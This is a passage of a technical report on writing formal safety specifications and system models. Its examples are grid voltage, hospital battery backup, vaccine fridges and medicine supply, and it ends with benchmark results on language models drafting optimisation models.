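G (216.2 ≤ V ≤ 253)

For many customers this formula is already false. Up to 5% of low-voltage customers have sustained voltages above 253 volts, according to the Institution of Engineering and Technology in IET's *Voltage Management in a Net Zero Electricity System*. The regulations themselves require compliance only "save in exceptional circumstances". If X means that circumstances are exceptional, ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies", the formula becomes:

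G (¬X ⇒ 216.2 ≤ V ≤ 253)

Somebody now has to define X. A storm that brings down a power line would probably count. But UK Power Networks' *Experiencing issues caused by voltage changes?* also attributes short excursions to sudden changes in local electricity use, which are normal. If the operator can declare X whenever it likes, it can satisfy the formula without controlling the voltage. X should therefore depend on events the operator cannot declare, such as a physical fault that protective equipment has recorded.

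Alternatively, the formula can limit how likely an excursion is. Probabilistic temporal logic adds an operator P for this:

P≥0.999 [ G≤1 week (216.2 ≤ V ≤ 253) ]

This means that the chance of a whole week without an excursion is at least 99.9%, which is much stricter than keeping the voltage within limits 99.9% of the time. A week contains 1,008 ten-minute readings. If each independently has a 0.1% chance of being outside the range, the chance of at least one bad reading in the week is about 64%. To reduce that weekly chance to 0.1%, the chance per reading would have to be about one in a million. Real excursions tend to cluster, because a sunny afternoon can keep the voltage high for hours, so the same share of bad readings would fall in fewer weeks.

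The formula must also state whose voltage V is. If a million customers are within limits 99.9% of the time on average, a thousand of them could be outside the limits permanently. To prevent this, the bound has to apply to each customer separately.

The limits may also change. *Modernising Statutory Voltage Limits* (Dunk and Callum, 2025) sets out a proposal from the network companies to lower the minimum to 207 volts. A formula should therefore refer to the limits by name and record their source and date, so that engineers can change them in one place and see which proofs to repeat. However, a new legal range may not change the voltage engineers aim for. Britain moved from a 240-volt standard to a 230-volt one in 1995, but Utility Week's *Pushing the limits* reports that the networks kept aiming for 240 volts and that the measured average is about 243.

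### Thirty minutes of backup

Suppose a hospital with a load of 2 megawatts (MW) wants a battery to provide 30 minutes of backup. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the battery must hold 2 MW × 0.5 hours = 1 megawatt-hour (MWh). If E is the stored energy, the obvious formula is:

G (E ≥ 1 MWh)

This would forbid the hospital ever to use the battery, because the stored energy could fall below 1 MWh as soon as an outage began. The hospital actually wants to keep the energy while the grid is working and to use it when the grid fails:

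G (grid on ⇒ E ≥ 1 MWh)

G (outage begins ⇒ G≤30 min (load served))

In FRET's English, the first of these is "whenever grid_on Battery shall immediately satisfy energy >= 1". With "upon" instead of "whenever", the rule would apply only at the moment the grid came back.

Even the corrected formulas fail after an outage, when the grid is on but the battery is empty. A 0.5 MW charger takes two hours to refill it, so "grid on" has to become "grid on for the past two hours". If a second outage comes within those two hours, the battery may not last 30 minutes, and this limit should be written into the guarantee. If 5% of the energy is lost during discharge, the battery must hold about 1.05 MWh. It must also be able to deliver 2 MW, since a battery limited to 1 MW could satisfy the energy formula and still leave half the hospital without power.

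### Where the probability goes

No backup system works every time, so the promise to serve the load needs a probability too. Its position in the formula matters:

P≥0.99 [ G≤1 week (outage begins ⇒ G≤30 min (load served)) ]

G (outage begins ⇒ P≥0.99 [ G≤30 min (load served) ])

A hospital with no battery satisfies the upper formula if more than 99% of weeks have no outage. The lower formula requires the backup to work in at least 99% of outages. Partly for this reason, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues placed probability limits after the condition when they added them to FRET (*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, 2025).

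The extended tool could express 334 (85%) of the 391 requirements that the researchers collected from research papers, a public benchmark and an industrial partner. Most of the requirements it could not express involved timing details, such as an event that must happen between 0.5 and 2 seconds from now. This figure of 85% is a generous estimate for organisations in general, because the researchers had already left out requirements that their logic could not express, including those about accumulated costs and long-run averages.

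The partner, the aerospace group RTX, supplied 21 requirements for a system that helps aircraft taxi, take off and land on their own. FRET could express all of them, but the two teams spent about 30 hours over several months checking that the formulas meant what RTX intended. In the English version of one requirement, a detector had to notice an intruder on the runway "with probability greater than 0.99%", which a detector that missed 99 of every 100 intruders would satisfy. The formula for that requirement set the threshold at 0.9999.

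### Comparison with doing nothing

Some absolute limits are out of reach whatever the controller does. If the local substation already supplies a street at 255 volts, a program that manages a few home batteries may be unable to bring it down to 253. For such cases, Ammann's 2026 programme thesis suggests an upper bound on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing:

P(harm if the controller acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + δ

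The number δ is the extra risk that people will accept. Setting δ = 0 gives HASH's rule that the system must never increase the risk of a temperature breach. Nobody can observe the same week both with and without the controller, so the comparison requires a model that can run twice with the same weather and demand.

If a requirement compares the controller with doing nothing, the team also has to define what "doing nothing" means. Home batteries can sit idle, but a grid control room that sent no instructions would soon cause a blackout, so the sensible comparison there is with present practice. If present practice is bad, a controller can pass this test and still do a great deal of harm, so it is safer to add an absolute limit wherever one is achievable.

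### Making a vague legal word exact

The voltage rule at least starts with numbers, whereas traffic law often doesn't. German drivers must keep far enough from the vehicle in front to be able to stop if it suddenly brakes. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated this and other motorway rules into formulas. "Far enough" becomes a distance d that covers the driver's reaction time and the difference between the two cars' braking distances:

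d ≥ v·t + v²/2a − u²/2b

Here v is the speed of the car behind, a is how hard it can brake and t is the reaction time, while u and b are the speed and braking of the car in front. Suppose the car behind is travelling at 130 km/h and the one in front at 100 km/h, both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is one second. The gap must then be at least 69 metres. If the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead, it must be at least 79 metres. A court can decide after an accident what was reasonable, but the formula needs values for a, b and t in advance.

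The rule also needs an exception for when another car cuts in and leaves too short a gap. The formalised rule gives the driver behind a short time to restore the gap. Without this exception, a self-driving car would break the rule through no fault of its own.

### Combining safety with performance

The hospital could earn money by selling stored electricity when prices are high. A *hard limit* could combine this aim with safety by letting the controller sell only the energy stored above 1 MWh. Hard limits are easy to check, but they can be expensive. The upper voltage limit on Britain's 275-kilovolt network was lowered in 2017 from 10% to 9% above the nominal value. The system operator, NESO, reports taking actions solely to avoid exceeding this limit after a fault, and is reassessing it.

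Hard limits can also contradict each other. In one of the Lockheed Martin problems, an autopilot had to switch to standby when the pilot was in control, and to normal operation when the system was supported and its sensor data were good. Both conditions could be true at once, and in that case no autopilot could obey both rules. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues removed the conflict by applying the second rule only when the pilot was not in control, which in effect gave the pilot priority.

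*Ranked aims* extend this idea to a whole list. The controller satisfies the most important aim as well as it can, and uses the next one only to choose between equally good options. However, the smallest gain on a higher aim then outweighs any loss on a lower one. If reliability comes first and income second, the hospital will never sell any electricity, because a fuller battery is always slightly more reliable. A threshold solves this problem by counting reliability as satisfied once the battery holds enough for 30 minutes, after which the controller chooses by income.

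A *weighted sum* combines all the aims into one score. Suppose the score counts income in pounds and subtracts £500 for every megawatt-hour missing from the reserve. If recharging costs nothing, the controller will sell the reserve whenever the price rises above £500. Prices tend to rise when electricity is scarce, so the hospital would lose its backup just when it was most likely to need it. A larger penalty makes this rarer, but with any finite penalty the controller will still sell if the price is high enough.

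Weighted sums can also rule out compromises. Suppose three plans have costs and delays of (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), where lower numbers are better. Even if everybody involved would prefer the middle plan, no choice of weights will select it, because one of the extremes always scores better.

Many problems therefore need a mixture. The hospital could set a hard limit on the reserve, use a probability for the backup's performance, and leave income as the objective. It would still need a ranking for outages longer than 30 minutes, so that the operating theatres keep power longer than the offices.

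### Where the risk number comes from

The 0.99 in the hospital's formula was only an example. Established industries have derived their limits in different ways and for different quantities.

| Field | Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner certification | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Each type of failure that would be catastrophic |
| IEC 61508, strictest level | Below 1 in 100 million per hour | Dangerous failures of one safety function in continuous use |
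| IEC 61508, least strict level | Below 1 in 100,000 per hour | The same |
| Nuclear power | Often below 1 in 10,000 per year | Dangerous failure of a system |
| UK limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | Death of an individual |
| UK limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of an individual |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million per year | Death of an individual |

The aviation figure came from accident records. Historically, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per ten million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the total equally, which gave a limit of one per billion hours for each. A team that copies this number for a system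 with ten thousand ways to fail would accept a hundred times the total risk.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four levels of reliability, and engineers choose one according to how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. Hourly rates can mislead, because a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour means a dangerous failure about every 11 years in continuous use. The nuclear figure comes from Dalrymple, and the UK limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

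To use such a limit in a formula, the hospital has to convert it into a limit on the chance that the backup fails. Suppose the hospital has one outage a year, and a failure of the backup would kill a long-stay patient on a ventilator one time in ten. If q is the chance that the backup fails in an outage, the patient's yearly risk of death from such failures is 0.1 × q. To keep this within the UK limit for the public, q must be at most 1 in 1,000, so the 0.99 in the formula has to become 0.999. At the "broadly acceptable" level, q must be at most 1 in 100,000. The patient also faces other hazards, so backup failures should account for only part of the total permitted risk.

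British law requires an employer to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when they are already below the upper limit. This means reducing them until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. That duty is hard to express in a specification that a controller can satisfy completely. The hospital can compare the costs of safer options, such as a second battery, before it fixes the number in the specification, and repeat the comparison when prices or technology change.

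### Who may set it

An engineer can calculate what a risk limit implies, but usually has no authority to choose it for other people. Britain has a formal procedure for choosing the limit for one risk on its electricity grid. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) weighs cost against the risk of running the grid with less inertia, the resistance to sudden changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide. NESO consulted on its proposal and then submitted it to the energy regulator, Ofgem, which asked for more information in December 2025. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025), Ofgem said its main concern was the level of detail in the assumptions behind the recommendations. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) records that the regulator approved the policy in May 2026 after receiving more evidence.

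An official number may differ from the one people use. The Panel of Technical Experts, which reviews calculations of how much generating capacity Britain needs, noted in its *2025 Report* (2025) that NESO had added a "risk premium" to its results. The panel wanted the government to consider whether its published reliability standard still matched the appetite for risk implied by the actual targets. A team that copied the published standard might therefore build a controller that the grid's managers considered too risky.

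The proposal to lower the minimum voltage limit shows how affected groups can disagree. A lower minimum would let networks reduce voltages generally, which would leave more room for rooftop solar panels. But Dunk (2026) notes in *Why changing the UK's voltage limit matters* that the present limits were conservatively high to protect customers at the ends of the lines. Citizens Advice's *Response to ENA's Statutory Voltage Limits Consultation* accepts that the whole system might benefit, but finds the evidence insufficient for an immediate decision and objects that the networks had not assessed alternatives. The IET, in *Statutory voltage limits consultation from Energy Networks Association*, supports a change only as part of a wider strategy. According to the UK government's response, an independent review had recommended removing the limits from legislation so that industry and "stakeholders"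 could set them. That would make the limits easier to change, but it would also matter more who counted as a stakeholder.

Ammann proposes that affected groups deliberate over acceptable risks, and that researchers develop mathematical bargaining methods to combine the groups' preferences. The best-known method, which John Nash published in 1950, measures how much each side gains compared with having no agreement, then chooses the option with the largest product of those gains. If one option gives two groups gains of 8 and 1, and another gives each of them 4, adding the gains favours the first option by 9 to 8, while multiplying them, as Nash's method does, favours the second by 16 to 8.

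The result depends on who takes part and what happens if they fail to agree, so a group that benefits from the present arrangement has a strong position. Some of the people affected, such as future patients, cannot take part. A separate cap on the risk to any individual, like the UK limits, at least restricts how much danger the participants can agree to impose on them.

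## Building the model of the system

The formulas for the hospital's battery and the pharmacy's stock refer to quantities that change over time, and the model has to describe those changes. To build it, a team has to choose a type of mathematics and a way to represent uncertainty, and then leave out most details of the real world.

### Four types of model

An *optimisation program* consists of unknown quantities, constraints on them and an objective. It suits a medicine depot that has to divide today's stock among several hospitals. If x is the number of packs sent to a hospital, c the delivery cost per pack, d the hospital's minimum need and S the depot's stock, the program is:

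minimise Σ c·x, subject to x ≥ d for every hospital and Σ x ≤ S

A solver finds the cheapest plan or proves that no plan meets every need. But it gives a single plan, which doesn't include what the depot should do if a lorry breaks down tomorrow.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and a reward or cost. A water company could use one to decide each month whether to replace a pump that is new, worn or broken. The company could calculate which replacement rule costs least on average, or how likely the pump is to break within a year under a given rule. The designers of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X modelled encounters between aircraft in this way. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the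 state must include anything from the past that affects them. If repaired pumps fail sooner than new ones, "repaired" must be a separate state.

*Differential equations* describe continuous change. Suppose a hospital wants to know how long its vaccine fridge stays cold in a power cut. The fridge warms in proportion to the difference between its temperature T and the room's, which is 25°C:

dT/dt = (25 − T)/20

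Time is in hours, and the 20 measures how well the fridge is insulated. Starting from 5°C, the fridge reaches 8°C, the usual upper limit for vaccines, after 3.25 hours.

A *hybrid model* combines continuous change with discrete switches, such as the fridge's thermostat. Suppose the thermostat checks the temperature every ten minutes and starts the compressor if it has reached 7°C. The fridge can then warm to 7.15°C between checks. If the power fails at that temperature, the vaccines have just over 58 minutes before they get too warm. The earlier answer was correct for a fridge at 5°C, but the power could fail when the fridge is warmer.

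Hybrid models are also the hardest of the four to analyse. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid model whether it ever reaches a forbidden state, so verifiers often calculate a larger set of states that is guaranteed to include every reachable one.

### Three ways to state uncertainty

Suppose the pharmacy now holds enough stock to cover one missed Monday delivery, but not two in a row. Its supplier has missed two deliveries in the past 208 weeks. If demand is constant, the estimated risk of a shortage over the next year depends on how the model represents this delivery record.

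| What the model states | What follows for one year |
|---|---|
| Each delivery fails with a probability of 1% | The risk of a shortage is 0.5% |
| Each delivery fails with a probability between 0 and 3%, whatever happened before | The risk is at most 4.4% |
| Any two deliveries may fail, but no more | A shortage is possible; with stock to cover two missed deliveries, it is impossible |

The 1% is the best estimate from the records, and the model treats it as exact. The 3% is an upper limit that the same records support with 95% confidence. Accounting for this uncertainty makes the guaranteed risk almost nine times as high, although nothing about the supplier has changed.

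An MDP with ranges instead of exact probabilities is an interval MDP, the simplest kind of *robust MDP*. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe such models as a game. The controller chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent called "nature" chooses the worst probabilities that the model allows. If V(s) is the best total reward the controller can guarantee from state s, and R is the immediate reward, then:

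V(s) = max over actions [ R + min over allowed P of Σ P(s′)·V(s′) ]

When probabilities are given as ranges, the worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose a delivery is on time with a probability of at least 0.85, late with 0.01 to 0.15, and missing with 0.01 to 0.05. The calculation first gives each outcome its minimum, which adds up to 0.87, then assigns the remaining 0.13, starting with the worst outcome. "Missing" rises to its maximum of 0.05, "late" gets the other 0.09 and reaches 0.10, and "on time" stays at 0.85. A computer repeats this for every state and action until the values converge.

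A worst-case analysis over a set of possibilities uses no probabilities. It suits events such as strikes or deliberate attacks, for which nobody can justify a probability, and physical tolerances, for which a manufacturer gives only limits. The guarantee covers every case in the set and no others, so if the set allows for at most two missed deliveries, a third could still cause a shortage.

Ranges can mislead if failures cluster. Suppose a delivery fails 1% of the time after a successful one, but half the time after a missed one, because strikes last for weeks. About 2% of all deliveries fail, which is within the range of 0 to 3%. But the yearly risk of a shortage is about 22%. The model underestimates this risk because its range has to hold every week, including the week after a failure. Adding "strike" as a state would fix this.

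The guarantee also depends on what nature may observe. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose outcomes depend in opposite ways on one unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The controller can guarantee an expected reward of only 55 if nature sees the action before setting the probability, compared with 75 if nature must set it without seeing the action. An unknown but fixed property of a machine does not react to the controller, so a guarantee of 55 would be needlessly cautious. However, when unknown probabilities in different states depend on each other, even evaluating a given controller is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. A modeller may therefore ignore the dependence and accept the more cautious guarantee.

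Dalrymple and colleagues also allow guarantees relative to a probability distribution over whole models. If the pharmacist gives 90% weight to a failure rate of 1% and 10% to a rate of 3%, the yearly risk averages 0.9%. That average is useful for comparing costs, but it understates the risk if the failure rate is actually 3%.

### Models that allow more than reality does

An *over-approximation* is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. A proof that the model never breaks a limit therefore also holds for the real system.

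For the fridge, the hospital could model the room temperature as anywhere from 18 to 30°C and the insulation figure as anywhere from 16 to 24 hours. The guaranteed time would then fall from 58 minutes to 32. Staff would usually have longer, but they would have to plan for a hot room and poor insulation at once, even if the two never occur together.

A model can be accurate without being an over-approximation. Network engineers often use a linear model of voltage that ignores the power lost in the wires. Suppose a house draws 12 kW through a line with a resistance of 0.25 ohms, from a supply at 230 volts. The linear model predicts 216.6 volts at the house, which is above Britain's legal minimum of 216.2, but the true value is 216.1, which is below it. Because losses lower the voltage, the linear model overestimates it. Engineers can therefore safely use the model to show that voltage stays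 below the upper limit, but they must add a margin when checking the lower one.

*Controller- and Communication-Aware Flexibility Margins for Electric Distribution Networks* (2026) uses a linear model to certify how much flexibility a network can offer, then compares the results with non-linear simulations, which cover only the cases tried.

Engineers can also build an over-approximation from measurements. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) starts with a model that makes exact predictions and adds a disturbance that can take any value in a bounded set. It then looks for the set that keeps the predicted ranges as small as possible while they still contain every measurement. If a test showed the fridge warming 0.3°C per hour faster than predicted, the set would have to include a disturbance of that size,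 equivalent to the room being six degrees warmer. Engineers can use the predicted ranges to check safety, for example by confirming that the region a self-driving car could reach never overlaps the region that other traffic could occupy.

A model that contains all past measurements may still fail to contain future ones. The method therefore assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the tests, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Under this assumption, after 99 tests of the fridge, the chance that the next power cut warms it faster than every test did is at most 1 in 100. Tests done only in winter would not justify this bound for a power cut in July.

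Which properties carry over from the model to the real system also depends on how the model contains the real system's behaviour. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) explains that if the model's range contains the real output at each moment, any output that the model cannot reach is also impossible in reality. This is enough for a claim like "the fridge never exceeds 8°C", but not for "the fridge never warms by more than 1°C in an hour", which compares two moments in the same run. For claims of the second kind, the model has to reproduce whole histories, a stricter condition that *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) calls trace conformance.

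### Choosing the level of detail

A team can begin with a coarse over-approximation of the system and try to prove that it meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the model is detailed enough. If it fails, the verifier can often produce a behaviour that violates the specification, and the team checks whether the real system could behave that way. If so, the team has to change the controller or the equipment. Otherwise, the team adds the detail to the model that rules the behaviour out.

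Suppose the hospital relies on a mobile generator that takes up to 40 minutes to arrive and start. The fridge's guarantee of 32 minutes is too short, and the proof fails for a room at 30°C. The hospital logs the room's temperature and finds that air conditioning on a separate supply keeps it at or below 25°C. Adding that limit to the model raises the guarantee to 44 minutes, so the proof succeeds. The hospital did not need to model the shelves or the individual vials.

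In its 2024 call, ARIA asked its pilot teams for a "curriculum" of test problems for each application, ordered from simple to complex. Teams had to write the first models by hand or find existing ones, and would get AI tools only in a second phase. ARIA started the pilots early so that the needs of real users could shape those tools. A curriculum also makes failures easier to locate, because each problem adds only a few difficulties to the one before. A curriculum for an electricity distribution network could have three stages.

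**One battery.** Mylonas, Varvarigos and Tsaousoglou (2025), in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources*, model a battery's stored energy e as:

next e = e + Δt·(0.9·power in − power out/0.9)

The battery holds 25 kWh, charges or discharges at up to 5 kW with 90% efficiency each way, and must end the day at least half full. This model is simple enough to check the answers by hand. If the battery starts full, supplying 5 kW for four hours uses 22.2 kWh and leaves 2.8 kWh. It then needs about two hours and ten minutes of charging at 5 kW to be half full again.

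**One feeder.** A feeder is a line that carries electricity from a substation to local customers. Mylonas and colleagues use a standard test feeder with 33 connection points and put batteries and solar panels in five buildings. Each battery now affects its neighbours' voltage. Between two connected points, the squared voltage changes from v to v′:

v′ = v − 2(R·P + X·Q) + (R² + X²)·I²

R and X are the line's resistance and reactance, I is the current, P is the power that does useful work, and Q is the power that flows back and forth without doing any. As with the drugs that share a refrigerator, the number of combinations grows quickly with each battery added. Five batteries that each hold a whole number of kilowatt-hours from 0 to 25 have almost 12 million possible combinations of charge levels.

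The researchers trained a controller to earn money from the batteries and from reducing the buildings' demand, and added a safety layer that adjusts any action predicted to break a voltage limit. In a simulated test week, the controller caused no violations and earned 12% less than a perfect plan made with hindsight. Two controllers without the layer earned 15% and 16% less, and caused one and three violations respectively. A team could then move to a more realistic feeder, such as the one in the 2026 flexibility study, which has 162 connection points and 135 loads.

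A model of a power network may have to include thousands of devices, as well as weather and faults. *Probabilistic Flexibility Aggregation of DERs for Ancillary Services Provision* (2025) reports that solving large networks directly takes too long, so it handles them one feeder at a time. The feeders still share equipment, however. Lowering a transformer's rating from 30 to 27 megawatts limited the flexibility that the five networks it served could offer together.

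Weather also affects many of the devices at once, as an epidemic would affect many of the pharmacies. If the output of each of 1,000 rooftop solar systems has a standard deviation of 1 kW, their total output has a standard deviation of about 32 kW when they vary independently, but 1,000 kW when a bank of cloud makes them all rise and fall together. Faults change the network itself, so the model becomes hybrid. A network with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single faults and 499,500 possible pairs of faults, and the team has to decide whether the guarantee covers pairs.

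### Data, simulators and gaps

For an MDP, the records must show the state before each decision, the action taken, and the state that followed. Monthly totals from the pharmacy would not show how many packs were on the shelf when somebody placed an order. For differential equations, sensors must take readings often enough to track the quantity as it changes. A fridge that loses power at 7°C warms by almost a degree in the first hour, which an hourly reading could miss.

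Every estimated parameter also needs an error bound. The 3% limit for missed deliveries is the highest failure rate at which the pharmacy would still have a 5% chance of seeing two or fewer failures in 208 weeks. Lowering this limit to 1.5% would take about 1,700 weeks of records, or more than 30 years, if the observed rate stayed at 1%. Pooling records from other pharmacies would be faster, but records from pharmacies served by the same lorry are not independent.

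If data are missing, the simplest safe response is to widen the range to include every physically possible value and see whether the guarantee is still useful. If it isn't, the team can repeat the calculation with each unknown fixed in turn to find which measurement would help most. For the hospital, logging the room's temperature gained 12 minutes.

A team can also train a program to predict what it cannot measure. Mylonas and colleagues wanted battery owners to respect voltage limits without the network operator's data on its lines. They trained a linear predictor of voltage whose average error was 0.00138 of the nominal value, or about 0.3 volts on a 230-volt supply. But whether the actual voltage stays within limits depends on the largest error, and they proved no bound on that error, so their safety layer guarantees only that the *predicted* voltage stays within limits. They also generated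 the training data with power-flow calculations, which require the line data that the owners lack, so in practice the owners would need voltage measurements from across the network.

Simulators have a similar limitation. They can produce thousands of storms and faults that nobody has recorded, but a model fitted to a simulator's output inherits the simulator's assumptions. If the simulator treats line faults as independent, no amount of simulated data will show that one storm can bring down several lines.

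### Combining models built by different teams

A complete model of a medicine supply chain might include differential equations for the fridges, an MDP for orders and an optimisation program for deliveries, each from a different team. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis argues that committing to a single modelling language in advance would limit what people could use the tools for. ARIA is therefore funding a common foundation in which specialists can define their own languages and combine them. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this foundation to the relational model of 1970, which led to the database language SQL.

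The theory comes largely from *Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025). It treats each system as something that interacts with the rest of the world only through an interface, and describes separately how interfaces connect. The same rules cover differential equations, MDPs and Petri nets (diagrams of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them). The theory also covers maps between systems, such as the link between a detailed model and a coarser one. ARIA originally funded many teams to develop such theories. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), on the blog Azimuth, the mathematician John Baez reported that ARIA had removed all but a few teams from the main project to concentrate on core software, this theory and example applications.

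CatColab, from the non-profit Topos Institute, is a tool for building and combining models in this way. Suppose two hospitals each have a Petri net of their drug supply, and both draw on the same depot. If the two models run separately, each could allocate the depot's last pack to its own hospital. Combining them so that they share one place for the depot's stock prevents this, because a pack that one hospital takes is no longer available to the other.

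The published demonstrations are small. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), released in January, added the ability to reuse one model inside another. Its example used a predator-and-prey diagram twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass. The release could also check whether a Petri net can reach a given state, but its developers considered the software only just ready for serious discussions with experts in other fields. By June, *CatColab v0.6* (2026) could combine models in all of its languages by sharing variables. A connection to more advanced simulation software was still a proof of concept, and importing Petri nets from Petrinaut, HASH's editor, was experimental.

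Ink & Switch's *changing the frame* describes the same project's demonstration on real American airline records, in which each flight belongs to one direction of a journey and each direction belongs to a ticket. A rule requires a flight and its direction to belong to the same ticket, and a type checker tests such rules against the data. This catches inconsistent records before anyone builds a model on them, but it does not check how a system changes over time.

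To combine their proofs as well as their models, teams can use *assume-guarantee reasoning*, in which each team states what its part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. The fridge's team proves that the vaccines stay at or below 8°C if power cuts last no more than 44 minutes, the room is no warmer than 25°C, and the fridge has time to cool between cuts. The generator's team proves that power returns within 40 minutes. Because 40 is less than 44, the generator's guarantee meets the fridge's assumption about the length of power cuts. If the hospital switches to a generator that takes 50 minutes to restore power, that assumption is no longer met, but the proof about the fridge is still valid.

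Parts that affect each other are harder to separate. On a feeder, each battery's guarantee depends on voltages that all the other batteries influence. In *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020), Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta developed a method for such circular cases, but only for linear systems that affect each other weakly. They note that finding suitable assumptions and guarantees is much harder than using ones already supplied.

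Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, extended the general theory to proofs of stability. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that works like a measure of energy. If it keeps falling until the system reaches its resting point, the system must settle there. Capucci and Myers show how to combine these certificates when each part has enough margin to absorb the disturbance from its neighbours. They leave a software implementation to future work.

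## Using AI to draft the formal statement

A language model can now draft a formal statement from a description in ordinary language, and the draft often runs without errors. But the draft may still describe a different problem from the one its users have, and published accuracy scores are a poor guide to how often that happens.

### From a description to a draft

Suppose the manager of a medicine depot writes: "We have 900 packs of a vaccine. Hospital A needs 200 this week and Hospital B needs 150. Our refrigerated van carries 400 packs, and a trip costs £60 to A or £90 to B. What is the cheapest plan?"

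The language model first picks out the things involved (a depot, two hospitals and a van) and their quantities. It then proposes variables for what the manager can choose: a and b for the packs sent to each hospital, and m and n for the trips. From these it writes the objective and the constraints:

minimise 60m + 90n, subject to a ≥ 200, b ≥ 150, a + b ≤ 900, a ≤ 400m and b ≤ 400n

Ordinary software checks the draft's syntax and types. For example, it checks that the draft declares every variable it uses and never adds a number to a true-or-false value. If the check fails, the software sends the error message back to the language model, which repairs the draft. Many systems also run a solver and return its output to the model for another round of repair. In this example, the solver returns a plan of one trip to each hospital, for £150.

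The draft above contains an unstated assumption that one trip cannot serve both hospitals, but the manager never said whether it could. The van has room for all 350 packs, and if a round trip to both hospitals costs £110, the depot could save £40. A good drafting system asks about this before it writes the constraints.

### Business descriptions into optimisation models

Researchers usually test AI drafting by running the drafted model and comparing its optimal value with a reference answer, but many of the reference answers are wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, had specialists in operations research review three widely used test sets four times over a month. They found that 50%, 51% and 41% of the problems needed correction or clarification, for instance because data were missing, the problem had no solution or the stated answer was wrong. After the corrections, one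 small open language model's scores rose from 40–60% to 70–90%, with no change to the model. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) put the error rate in one of these sets, IndustryOR, at 54% or more.

Experts also disagree about the corrections. GPT-5, a 2025 model since superseded, scored 83% on Zhang and colleagues' cleaned version of IndustryOR, but 68% to 71% on versions cleaned by three other groups. The table compares these scores with the best published results in the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) and with scores on *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test built from paid consulting projects.

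| Test | Result | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| IndustryOR, original | 57%, best published | About half need correction |
| IndustryOR, cleaned by Zhang and colleagues | 83%, GPT-5 | Corrected by specialists |
| IndustryOR, cleaned by three other groups | 68–71%, GPT-5 | Corrected differently |
| RetailOpt-190, with many interacting constraints | 31%, best published | Verified by hand |
| OR-License | 88%, Grok 4.6 | Solutions that clients had accepted |

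Matching the optimal value doesn't prove that a draft is right. If the depot's draft left out a + b ≤ 900, the answer would still be £150, because this week's orders are well below the stock limit. The error would appear only in a week when the hospitals wanted more than the depot had. Zhang and colleagues checked 30 drafts with matching values by hand and found all of them correct, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%.

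OR-License uses a stricter test, with 31 tasks from ten industrial settings. An AI agent receives a simulated client's files, can question the client, and must deliver plans that pass hidden checks on every test case. Grok 4.6 succeeded in 88% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 85% and Claude Opus 5 in 77%, while the weakest of the eleven models succeeded in 45%. Plans that passed were on average about as good as the human experts' plans, so most of the gap between models and experts came from plans that broke a requirement. These success rates cover the whole job, including the programming, rather than drafting alone.

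Feedback from a solver helps a language model correct its draft. On one of the cleaned sets, GPT-5's score rose from 82% to 90% when it could revise its work over five turns. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the solver's plan stored more goods than the warehouse could hold. The language model detected the error and corrected a reversed inequality.

### Asking about gaps

Most of these tests supply a complete description, which real clients rarely do. In *Ask Before You Optimize*, Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 100 complete problems, hid facts that would change the mathematics, and let four language models question a simulated user who answered only the questions asked. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, uncovered all the important missing facts in 58% of cases, and the other three did so in 43% to 51%. The models often filled the remaining gaps with unconfirmed assumptions, for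 example that a courier must return to the starting point.

The researchers then had one model keep a written list of unresolved gaps and ask multiple-choice questions about them. Its success rate rose from 51% to 68%, but it asked about ten questions per case, up from two or three. When it asked open questions instead, it stopped too early in 41% of runs.

Agents also tend to ask most of their questions at the start. In OR-License, each model asked between 87% and 98% of its questions before writing any solver code. At most 37% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix, compared with 71% of the questions one model asked after it had a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks. This is partly because a late question usually concerns a problem the agent has already found. Still, a depot manager should expect to answer more questions after seeing the first plan.

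Some missing numbers affect the solution more than others, and *SAILOR* (2026) gives priority to questions whose answers would affect it. For the depot, it makes no difference whether the stock is 900 packs or 800, but a van that held only 300 packs could not serve both hospitals in one trip.

### Sentences into temporal logic

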